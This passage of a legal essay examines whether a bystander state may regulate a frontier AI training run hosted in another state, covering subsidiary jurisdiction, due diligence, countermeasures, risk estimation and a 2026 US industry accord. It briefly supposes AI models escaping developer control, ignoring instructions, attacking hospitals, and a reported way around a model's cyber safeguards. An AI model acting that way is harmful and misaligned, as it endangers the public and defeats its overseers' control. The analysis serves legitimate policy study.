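Most of the steps are straightforward with the invented figures. B publishes a draft rule and invites H, other governments and the developer to comment. H is clearly better placed to act, since it hosts both the developer and the training run. It has also failed to act, because it has no rule on training runs and no plan to adopt one.

H's inaction also harms the world, leaving it $600 million a year worse off. But B can fail the fourth step too. If the precautions cost $1.2 billion, they would cost the world more than they saved, and B could not regulate the developer even though its own people remained at risk. This is an advantage of Ryngaert's test over the effects doctrine, under which B mainly has to show that it would be harmed.

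At the fifth step, B finds no international body that supervises training runs, but governments might have been negotiating to create one for three years. The test sets no deadline, so if B must wait for as long as talks continue, H can protect its developer by prolonging them. It would be reasonable to expect B to negotiate seriously but not to wait for H to sign an agreement. The WTO Appellate Body took this approach in the shrimp and turtle dispute.

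A more awkward problem is that B is only one of many bystanders. Some have larger populations at risk, better regulators or companies that supply the developer's chips. If H has failed, one of those states is presumably the next best placed, and B should act only if that state fails too. Ryngaert's test compares a bystander with the state that has the strongest connection, but gives little guidance on choosing between bystanders.

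Ryngaert recognises that regulation could become chaotic if many bystander states act at once. He proposes that they defer to the state with the stronger interest, which works when one bystander's interest is clearly the strongest. For a worldwide hazard, the bystanders would probably have to agree on who acts first.

### Whether AI instruments recognise the interest

Even if B passes all five steps, Ryngaert's 2020 argument is strongest when an international instrument recognises the interest B wants to protect. Governments have adopted several texts on AI. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models and describes many of the risks as inherently international. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a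 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It covers the whole life cycle of civilian systems, including development and testing.

These texts would help B show that others share its worry, particularly if H had supported them. But neither is binding or sets a standard that H's developer has failed to meet. Agreement was also weaker at the later Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement that about sixty countries supported.

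The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, legally requires the states that ratify it to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, it mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it largely doesn't cover training runs. None of these instruments gives one state authority over training in another.

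Recognition of AI risk is therefore closer to the recognition climate change had in 1988, after the General Assembly's resolution, than to what it had by the Paris Agreement. That is probably not enough to make up for B's weak link. B would do better to rely on a more specific interest that states have already protected. For instance, a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from making biological weapons. B could cite that resolution to support a rule against training models that give substantial help with such weapons, but not to support a general licensing scheme for large models.

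In his chapter for Sela and Amir, Ryngaert also argues that a state can sometimes act alone on problems where governments have agreed nothing. If climate negotiations had failed completely although all the evidence pointed to a catastrophe, he would still regard unilateral action as legitimate, provided the acting state could show that its action would probably benefit the world. Preventing a disaster would then matter more than the formal rule that states must consent.

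This would let B act without any legal instrument, but its case would depend heavily on the evidence. Ryngaert's example assumes scientific agreement about the danger, whereas governments have not agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is. B would have to show that a specific danger was real before it could claim that its rule left the world better off.

Ryngaert's treatment of *global public goods*, which are benefits nobody can be kept from enjoying, shows a similar gap. He separates goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as a stable climate, from "weakest link" goods, which a single outsider can ruin. States have to divide the burden of a combined effort, so those affected should have a say in how they divide it. Protecting a weakest-link good mainly requires stopping the outsider, and Ryngaert is readier to let other states do that without consent.

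Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a weakest-link good, because one careless developer might be enough to cause one. But Ryngaert's examples of weakest links are piracy, terrorism and international crimes, which the law already prohibits. H's developer is the weakest link even though it has broken no international rule.

### Power

Nico Krisch, a scholar of international law, has written one of the best-known accounts of how states now get around the need for consent. He argues that, with so many states in the world, a system based on consent is biased against effective action on global public goods. But in a 2014 article that Ryngaert quotes, he also objects that acting without consent "does away only with the consent of the less powerful" and can easily become a tool of hierarchy and control.

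The United States has used extraterritorial law the most, followed by the EU and some European states. The African Union complained in 2008 and 2009 about the abuse of universal jurisdiction, and China has argued that such jurisdiction exists only for piracy. China protested when a Spanish court pursued former Chinese leaders over Tibet, and in 2014 Spain's parliament narrowed the law that had allowed the case.

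Ryngaert replies that power also shapes treaty negotiations, and that a weak state may have to make humiliating compromises in them that it could avoid by legislating alone. Weaker states have sometimes used jurisdiction this way. An Argentine judge has investigated Franco-era crimes in Spain, and in 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court required the police to investigate torture in Zimbabwe. Ryngaert also argues that strong states may have a duty to do more because they are able to. In the chapter for Sela and Amir, he points to the praise American prosecutors received for charging football officials with corruption in 2015. His evidence for this praise is two articles in the British press, which is weak compared with the African Union's complaints.

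His more substantial answer is a set of restraints on the acting state. Three of them would matter to B:

- Participation: the foreign states, companies and people whom a rule affects get a say in how the acting state designs and enforces it.
- Equivalence: the acting state withdraws its rule when the home state or an international body provides comparable protection.
- Compensation: the acting state pays at least part of what the rule costs those on whom it falls.

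Participation would partly answer Criddle's complaint, since H's people would have a voice in B's rule, though still no vote. But participation depends heavily on B's good faith. Ryngaert would let the acting state discard foreign comments that deny in bad faith that the common interest exists, and the acting state decides which comments those are. A government that was sure it was preventing a catastrophe might dismiss serious doubts as bad faith.

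Equivalence lets H regain control, because H can end B's involvement by adopting a decent rule of its own. Ryngaert takes the standard from the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that "equivalent" protection means comparable, not identical, protection. But someone has to judge whether H's protection is comparable. One of his examples is the Safe Harbor arrangement, under which American companies could satisfy the EU's data protection law. A few months after his lecture, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision the arrangement rested on.

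With the invented numbers, H would need $150 million a year in compensation to break even on the precautions. The other states together gain $750 million, so they could cover H's loss by each giving up a fifth of their gain. B would pay $200,000 a year and still be $800,000 better off. If B acts alone, however, it has to pay $150 million to protect itself from an expected loss of $1 million. Requiring full compensation would therefore keep small states from acting at all, though a rich bystander could perhaps afford it.

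Ryngaert sees this problem, and warns that states will not act if they have to pay too much. He would have them pay a poor home state more than a rich one, and pay nothing in some cases, since it would be abominable to compensate a torturer for his own imprisonment. Developing AI that endangers the world is not the same as torture, but people in B could fairly ask why they should pay H to stop endangering them.

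Ryngaert lists another restraint, *dual illegality*, under which a state applies its law abroad only to conduct that is also unlawful where it happens. This protects people from foreign rules they could not have expected, but it rules out intervention when the home state has no rule. B therefore cannot accept this restraint if its justification for acting is that H has not legislated.

Krisch's charge of empire fits many AI cases poorly because B would not be a strong state governing a weak one. The companies that train the largest models are mostly American or Chinese, so the home state would often be one of the two most powerful in the world. The charge would apply, however, if the United States used the same argument against a data centre in a poor country.

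### Why the right might go unused

Even when every state has the power to act, it may be that none does. For example, any state may prosecute pirates, whatever their nationality and whichever ship they attacked. According to figures from Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art, which Ryngaert reports, pirates carried out 1,158 attacks on the high seas between 1998 and 2009, and states brought 17 prosecutions on the basis of universal jurisdiction, equal to about 1.5% of the number of attacks.

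The percentage somewhat exaggerates the reluctance, because in many attacks nobody caught the pirates. But patrols also caught suspects and let them go, or handed them to Kenya, whose piracy courts other countries helped to fund. According to Ryngaert, states were reluctant to prosecute because some had no law under which to do so, trials were expensive, and an acquitted pirate might claim asylum. Above all, a government gains little from trying a foreigner who attacked a foreign ship with a foreign crew. Kontorovich and Art suggest that so few states use universal jurisdiction because every state has it, so each can leave prosecution to the others.

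Subsidiary jurisdiction gives the task to B, which has even less to gain from regulating than H did. Even if B's rule removed the danger completely, B would gain $1 million a year. If hiring engineers, inspecting models and fighting the developer in court cost more than that, B's taxpayers would lose money by saving the world $600 million. H's government declined to regulate for the same reason.

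Ryngaert replies that a state is more likely to act when it has some connection or interest of its own, since this shows which state is responsible. States police pollution from ships that enter their ports because dirty ships also threaten their own coasts. He admits in the summary of his 2020 book that selfless intervention remains "somewhat of a mirage", and that states rarely act for the common good unless they also gain something. Germany, for example, has vigorously prosecuted Syrian war criminals, perhaps partly because it hosts many of their victims.

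For AI, this would favour bystander states with a lot to lose. A state that bore 10% of the worldwide loss would gain $100 million a year from the precautions, more than enough to pay for a regulator. But such a state would almost certainly have a large population and economy, which raises Krisch's worry about power again. A group of small states could instead copy the arrangement with Kenya by choosing one member to regulate and sharing the cost. The chosen state's duty would then be clear, and its rule would have more support abroad.

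Ryngaert finds little evidence that home states would neglect their own duties if bystanders acted too readily. The British and Dutch governments argued in *Kiobel* that states would do so if victims could find a remedy elsewhere, but he suspects that the two governments mainly wanted to protect Shell. He points to Spain's indictment of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, which encouraged prosecutions of torturers in Chile and elsewhere in South America. If H reacted similarly, even a rule that B could hardly enforce might be useful, because it could embarrass H's government into writing a better one.

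## The case for holding the home state responsible instead

H's government could send inspectors into the data centre, question the engineers and stop the training run, and no bystander can do any of that without H's consent. B could therefore direct its demands at that government rather than at the developer, as Criddle prefers. Every state has a duty to prevent activities on its territory from causing serious harm to others. If H is breaching that duty, B has a legal claim against H that doesn't depend on jurisdiction over people there.

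### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States complained to Canada's government, and the two agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". The tribunal also wrote operating rules for the smelter. It could do so because both governments had asked it to, whereas Washington's legislature would have had no such consent to write rules for a factory in Canada.

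The duty soon extended beyond air pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the judges found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. They held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out what a state must do to meet this duty. It must license hazardous activities in advance and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least minimise the risk. States have not made the articles into a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*).

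The articles cover only harm that results from the *physical consequences* of an activity, which makes them harder for B to rely on. According to the commentary, they cover the danger that stored weapons explode, but not the danger that somebody uses the weapons in a war. By analogy, they would more plausibly cover a model that escapes its developer's control than one that a terrorist uses to design a pathogen. Even an escape is a doubtful case, because software does its damage through instructions and is not itself explosive or poisonous.

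In an advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (2025) held that the duty of prevention applies to the global climate. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, like the smelter's fumes. The court also held that the duty can arise before anyone has suffered harm, and that whether a risk is significant depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion therefore fits more easily under this duty than under the effects doctrine.

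Some governments also argued that a state is not responsible for what private companies emit. The judges replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies. So B would only have to show that H did not take the measures it should have taken, not that the developer acted on H's behalf. If the developer is incorporated in one state and trains its model in another, B could make a claim against each state separately.

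Advisory opinions do not bind states, though the law firm Slaughter and May describes them as highly persuasive. The American Society of International Law says this is only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. The larger difficulty is that the opinion concerns the environment, and no international court seems to have applied the duty to AI. B could answer that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal also mentioned injury to persons and property, and that *Corfu Channel* did not concern the environment.

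### What H would have to do

Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so H does not breach it merely because an accident happens. The International Court of Justice described what the effort involves for climate change, and the 2001 articles add some details. For a dangerous training run, H would have to do roughly the following:

1. Find out about the risk. A state must actively look for the scientific information it needs. H could not excuse itself by saying that the developer never told it anything.
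2. Assess the risk before the activity starts. Each state decides what its assessments must contain, in proportion to the danger.
3. Make rules that bind private companies, with an authority to administer them and a way to enforce them.
4. Supervise the companies. A law that nobody enforces is not enough.
5. Notify the states at risk. Under the 2001 articles, H should then wait up to six months for their replies before it authorises the activity. It may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that protects industrial secrets, which could include most of what B wants to know about a new model.
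6. Consult those states in good faith and look for a fair balance of interests. If the talks fail, H may still go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

The standard gets stricter as the harm becomes more likely or more serious, and a rich state with a capable government must do more than a poor one. During the drafting of the 2001 articles, governments asked whether negotiating a balance of interests would weaken the duty. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur thought it would not.

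H has no rules on training runs, so it appears to fail at the third step at the latest. It is less clear that B can complain before an accident. In a 2007 case about Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The 2025 opinion is more helpful to B. The judges wrote that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act causes harm, and that damage matters only for reparation, but they were discussing a climate that emissions had already harmed.

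B's safest claim before an accident is therefore procedural. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. Nicaragua's remedy was a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law.

### The argued duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They refer to the law on cross-border harm only briefly. Their argument rests mainly on the precautionary principle and the right to life, and runs as follows:

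- Under the precautionary principle, if an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments developed the principle for the environment but have also used it for chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, so it has become a general principle of international law.
- Experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. In a 2022 survey that the article cites, over a third of researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The principle exists for this kind of disagreement.
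- The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. For dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision.
- A state's duty extends to people abroad whom activities on its territory endanger, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted for environmental damage in 2017.

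H would therefore have to regulate its developer. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because courts and committees can already hear complaints under it.

The first premise is disputed. As the article acknowledges in its notes, the WTO Appellate Body wrote in 1998 that the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. The climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence, but it also concerns the environment.

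The right to life cases also offer less support for acting on an uncertain danger than the article suggests. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after an expert report had warned of that danger. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent, but most of the committee found no violation of the right to life.

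People in B would have a further problem because they don't live in H. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other states over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. The Inter-American court takes a broader view of jurisdiction, but the United States has never accepted its authority. H's own residents would not face this obstacle. On the same day, the European court ruled for an association of older Swiss women, holding that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. In the example, people in H bear a quarter of the expected loss, so B might achieve more by supporting a case they bring.

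### How much evidence, and for which rule?

The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required clear and convincing evidence, but in that case the smelter's fumes had already damaged crops. Nobody can meet that standard for an accident that has never happened. The International Court of Justice accepted a much lower threshold from the law of the sea, under which a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Test results showing that models help with dangerous biology or ignore their instructions could plausibly meet that threshold.

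This threshold would give B only part of what it wants. The judges called the standard for climate change stringent because the science had established the risk beyond dispute, and governments have no comparable agreement about AI catastrophes. The most sensible reading is that H's duty grows with the evidence. H must investigate and assess the risk once there are plausible indications of it, which is fairly inexpensive, but it would have to spend $400 million a year on precautions only if the evidence were stronger.

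B could try to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must show its model is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because the developer knows most about the model, but admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their border river.

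Even if H must act, it can usually choose how, so B could not insist on its own outside test. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. H must still meet a minimum, since a state with no law, no regulator and no assessment has hardly made a proper effort. H's choice could also narrow over time, because courts consider international standards, including non-binding ones, when they judge diligence. If most states with large developers came to require outside tests, H would find it harder to justify not doing so.

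On a weaker reading, the precautionary principle permits states to act but does not oblige them to. This reading may help B more than it helps anyone trying to compel H. In a 2001 dispute about asbestos, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. B could cite that ruling to defend a safety condition on models sold in its own market.

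### Asking, negotiating and suing

B would normally start by asking H for information and talks. In 2001 Ireland asked an international tribunal to stop a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea from opening. The tribunal refused, but ordered both governments to exchange information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them. Under the 2001 articles, if two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can request an impartial fact-finding commission. Such a commission would suit a disagreement about the odds of an accident, but without a treaty B cannot force H to take part.

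B can sue H only if H has accepted a court's jurisdiction. Roughly 75 states have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, many of them with exceptions. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and China's present government has never given one.

H might also object that B has not been harmed yet. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that every state owes all other states duties to protect the climate, known as *erga omnes* duties, because everyone has an interest in shared goods like the atmosphere. If one of these duties is breached, a state that has not been injured can demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim money for itself.

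In *Common Interests and Common Spaces*, Lo Giacco and McGarry (2025) trace this idea through earlier judgments. Belgium sued Senegal under the convention against torture, and The Gambia sued Myanmar under the genocide convention, although neither was the injured state. In both cases, the treaty's parties owed the duty to one another, and the treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no clause giving the court jurisdiction and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

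It is also uncertain whether states owe everyone a duty to prevent AI disasters. A data centre in H is not a shared space like the atmosphere, but if the worst accidents would endanger people everywhere, all states have much the same interest in preventing them.

B could avoid the problem of consent by asking the General Assembly to request another advisory opinion. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the one on climate change. In that opinion, the judges declined to say whether any particular state had broken the law. They would probably do the same for AI, but they could settle whether the duty of prevention covers a training run.

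### Countermeasures and necessity

If H is in breach and ignores B's complaints, B might take countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under an aviation agreement with H. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), B must normally first call on H to comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must end when H complies. If a court later finds that H did nothing wrong, B will have broken the law by taking them.

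Lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, and before an accident H can deny that B has suffered any injury of its own. Article 54 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves every state's right to take "lawful measures" against a breach of a duty owed to all, but it does not settle the dispute because it does not define which measures are lawful. On the narrow reading, B may only take unfriendly steps that were already legal, such as refusing visas.

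Supporters of a wider right cite state practice. In 1998 European governments banned Yugoslavia's airline over the repression in Kosovo, although Britain's air agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. In 2022 many states that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. Opponents answer that mostly Western states have taken such measures, and that a general right would let powerful governments appoint themselves enforcers. The practice has grown since 2001, but it is still a weak basis for a small state to act on a contested risk.

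*Necessity* is a separate excuse that does not require a breach by H. A state may break a rule if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the duty. The Commission's examples include Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*.

Courts apply the excuse of necessity strictly. Hungary relied on it after abandoning its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice agreed that the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would not qualify. Necessity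 might excuse B if an escaped model were already attacking B's hospitals, but only while the emergency lasted, so it could not support a permanent licensing law.

### Why H's breach does not transfer its powers

The law on state responsibility does not give the wrongdoer's powers to the state that complains. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy returned and swept the mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The judges criticised Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties but held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Sending ships into another state's territory is more intrusive than passing a law, but the judgment shows that a state that fails in its duties does not lose its rights against the state it has injured.

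If a law B applies to H's developer would ordinarily violate a duty B owes to H, B might get around this by presenting the law as a countermeasure. That argument is fragile because B would have to qualify as an injured state, prove H's breach, and repeal the law once H complied. The law would also have to aim at changing the conduct of H's government, even though its burden would fall on a private company. At best, B would gain a temporary power to press H to regulate.

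### Speed and reach

A rule made by H would reach much further than one made by B. It would cover even a model that the developer uses only internally or never sells in B. It would also answer much of Criddle's complaint about self-determination.

But B could wait a long time for such a rule. Argentina sued Uruguay over the pulp mills in May 2006. One of the mills opened in November 2007, but the judgment came only in April 2010. The judges found that Uruguay had not properly informed or negotiated with Argentina, but let the mill keep running. The climate opinion took more than two years from the General Assembly's request, and a developer could train and replace several models in that time. B's parliament could pass a market condition sooner.

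B could do both by setting a condition for its own market while pressing H to regulate. It could also promise to accept H's rules once they offered comparable protection.

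## What can justify a home state's decision not to regulate

Ryngaert would let B step in only if H has failed to act, while Criddle would protect H's right to make its own choices. Both positions depend on whether a government that does not regulate its developers has failed to act or has made a choice.

### Three ways of not regulating

H could lack a rule on training runs for different reasons. Its parliament might have listened to the scientists and voted a bill down. Its government might have asked the developer to test its models voluntarily. Or it might have no engineers able to supervise the developer, which could easily happen if a foreign company built a data centre in a small, poor state.

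A vote against a bill is a decision, and people in H can reverse it at the next election. Relying on voluntary tests is also a decision, although its effect depends on what the company does. A state that is unable to regulate hasn't decided anything about the risk, so respect for its choices gives other states little reason to hold back. The same is true of a government that never considered regulating. It is easy to confuse with a government that considered regulation and rejected it, because neither has a law.

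The International Criminal Court's "unwilling or unable" test can help tell such cases apart. Under Article 17 of the court's statute, a state can pass the test without holding a trial, by investigating and genuinely deciding not to prosecute. Signs of unwillingness include shielding the suspect and unjustified delay. Inability means the state's justice system has collapsed or is unavailable. In 2013 the judges kept a case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's former ruler, partly because the Libyan government could not get custody of him from the militia holding him.

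In 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the court's appeals judges held that if a state is doing nothing about a case, there is no need to ask whether it is unwilling or unable.

Applied to AI, this test would depend heavily on whether H had studied the danger. If H had studied it and decided against a rule, B would have to show that the study was a sham, for example because the developer's own executives ran it. If H had never studied the danger, B would not have to show anything about H's motives. But the test is incomplete for decisions about risk. States that joined the court agree that war crimes deserve punishment, so an honest decision not to prosecute is usually about the evidence. An honest decision not to regulate AI can also depend on how much danger H finds acceptable, and Article 17 provides no way to decide whose danger counts.

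Financial regulators use a more demanding test. The EU lets foreign clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives, serve European banks only if their home state imposes equivalent, legally binding requirements and supervises and enforces them. Data protection has a similar test. In the 2015 judgment that ended Safe Harbor, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that companies may certify their own compliance, but only if somebody can detect violations and punish them in practice.

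Under an equivalence test, B would ask whether H's developer has a binding duty to reduce the risk of catastrophe and what happens if it ignores that duty. A voluntary promise would fail the test even if the developer kept it, because the promise isn't binding. A law that made the developer pay for any damage would do better, but a company worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss, so the law would deter the company much less than it should.

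Equivalence is too strict a test of whether H has failed, because it would let B act against any country whose law was weaker than B's. It works better as a test of when B should withdraw its own rule, which is how Ryngaert uses it.

### When refusal is right for the world

Neither test can show whether precautions are worth their cost. In the invented example, that depends on the odds of the accident. The precautions always cost $400 million a year, and H always bears a quarter of the loss:

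| Chance of the accident each year | World's expected loss | World's net gain from precautions | H's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $9.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $600 million | −$150 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | −$300 million | −$375 million |

At 1 in 1,000, H ought to regulate for its own citizens' sake, so refusing to regulate would be a mistake. At 1 in 10,000, refusing saves H money at everyone else's expense. At 1 in 100,000, a government that cared equally about everybody in the world would also refuse.

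The precautions break even for the world at odds of 1 in 25,000 ($400 million divided by $10 trillion), and for H alone at 1 in 6,250. H's interests conflict with the world's only between those odds, a narrow range because H bears so much of the loss itself. A small state that hosted the same developer and bore 1% of the loss would break even only at odds of 1 in 250.

Governments' estimates of the odds could easily differ by far more than a factor of four. Many disputes between H and B would therefore be about the probability of an accident, even if both sides argued about sovereignty. If H sincerely believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, it can defend its refusal to regulate without claiming any right to ignore foreigners.

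But H can't justify inaction merely by pointing out that experts disagree. Suppose its advisers think the estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right. The expected loss is then the average of $1 billion and $100 million, or $550 million, which is still more than the precautions cost. The precautions would be worthwhile for the world as long as the higher estimate had at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

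In the same example, knowing which estimate was right would be worth $150 million a year to the world, because it would give an even chance of avoiding a $300 million net loss on unnecessary precautions. A government that cites scientific doubt as a reason not to regulate should therefore be funding research to reduce that doubt.

### Who should estimate the risk

H has an obvious reason to prefer a low estimate of the risk. B is biased toward a high one, because H pays for the precautions. Even if the probability of harm were 1 in 100,000, the precautions would save B $100,000 a year in expected losses while making the world as a whole $300 million worse off. The developer knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to lose from a high estimate.

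In *Sovereignty and the Right to Be Left Alone*, the legal theorist Kumm (2016) argues that no state may settle such a question by itself. One of his examples is a state that builds nuclear power stations near its border, to safety standards that its neighbours consider dangerously low. Its politicians have an incentive to favour their own voters. Even if they tried to be fair, reasonable people could disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The neighbours have no equal standing in that state's politics, so Kumm thinks the state dominates them if it insists on its own answer, however democratic the state is. In his view, it has a duty to help build an impartial international procedure and to accept the results.

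Kumm's argument does not leave the decision to B, because he also objects when a powerful state enforces its own idea of justice without submitting to an impartial procedure. No such procedure exists for AI. Until one does, it seems fair to give less weight to the estimate of whichever government refuses to let outsiders check it.

Checking would be easier if governments assessed the size of the risk separately from whether it is acceptable. World trade law does this for food safety. An importing country may choose its own level of protection, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment, and in 1998 the EU lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef because its ban was not based on one. H and B could similarly appoint a joint panel of scientists. The panel would only need to say whether the chance was clearly above or below 1 in 25,000, though even that would involve a lot of judgement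 for an accident that has never happened.

Home states already make such judgements for everyone. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and AI companies discussed recent discoveries about cryptography at the White House on 3 December 2026. They repeated the American government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Banks worldwide depend on encryption. The assessment may well be right, but people in other countries have to trust it unless they can examine the discoveries themselves.

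### Reasons H might give

H's best answer to people abroad is that regulation would hurt them too. If a safety rule delayed a model that helps doctors find treatments, patients in B would also lose. Suppose the delay cost people outside H $700 million a year in lost benefits. The world's $600 million gain from the precautions would then become a $100 million loss. But H has to show the harm the rule itself would do. The enormous benefits of AI in general don't justify rejecting an outside test that would take three weeks and leave the model just as useful. The people who benefit may also be different from those at risk, since a farmer who never uses the model could still die in a pandemic that began with it.

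The cost to H's own industry gives people in B no additional reason to accept the risk. The $400 million already includes that cost, counted the same as a cost to anyone else. H would have to give its own companies' money extra weight to reach a different answer.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American tech trade group, has made a cost argument of this kind against state AI laws. It estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and even if it is correct, foreigners would receive little of the money. The argument that companies will leave is different because it concerns whether a rule would reduce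 the danger at all.

Strategic rivalry mostly justifies inaction to H's own citizens, who want their country to stay ahead of its rivals. It can also justify inaction to people in B if a more careless rival would take the lead once H slowed down. H would have to show that precautions would delay its developer and that the rival's models would be more dangerous. The rival can make the same argument about H. If both governments accept it, neither regulates, and people in B face two dangerous developers. Rivalry is therefore a better reason for H to negotiate with its rival than to do nothing indefinitely.

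Waiting for a treaty is a respectable reason not to regulate if H is trying to get one, but not if H opposes one. Kumm notes that sanctions are partly meant to assure states that they won't be the "sucker" who complies while others cheat, and H could reasonably want that assurance before spending $400 million a year. But H could still take cheap steps immediately, such as assessing the risk and making the developer report accidents. It could also pass a law that takes effect when its rival adopts a similar one.

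Lack of capacity excuses H's officials from blame, but it gives people in B no reason to accept the danger. *Subsidiarity in Global Governance* (Jachtenfuchs and Krisch 2016) describes subsidiarity as a presumption in favour of local decisions that good reasons can overcome, and notes that a state's low capacity often counts as such a reason. But the paper is about moving decisions up to international institutions, and it deliberately leaves out relations between states. So H's low capacity is a good argument for an international inspectorate, and a somewhat weaker one for letting B regulate. Before regulating, B should at least offer to lend H its inspectors. If H can't supervise a dangerous training run and refuses help, its best option is not to allow the run.

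Governments often give several of these reasons together, and it can be hard to tell which ones they believe. It can help to check whether H applies the same reasoning when it works against H's own interests. If a government calls the risk speculative when foreigners ask for safety tests, but treats it as serious when deciding who may use the model, it probably doesn't think the risk is speculative.

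### The United States in December 2026

Many of the companies that train the largest models are based in the United States, but in early December 2026 the country had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Its main safety measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September.

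Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and must make sure the models don't unintentionally hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

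None of this is legally binding. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The document allows that its measures may later become law. CNA reports that at the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by then.

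The government had used much stronger powers in June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), the department lifted the controls about three weeks later without ever having explained them.

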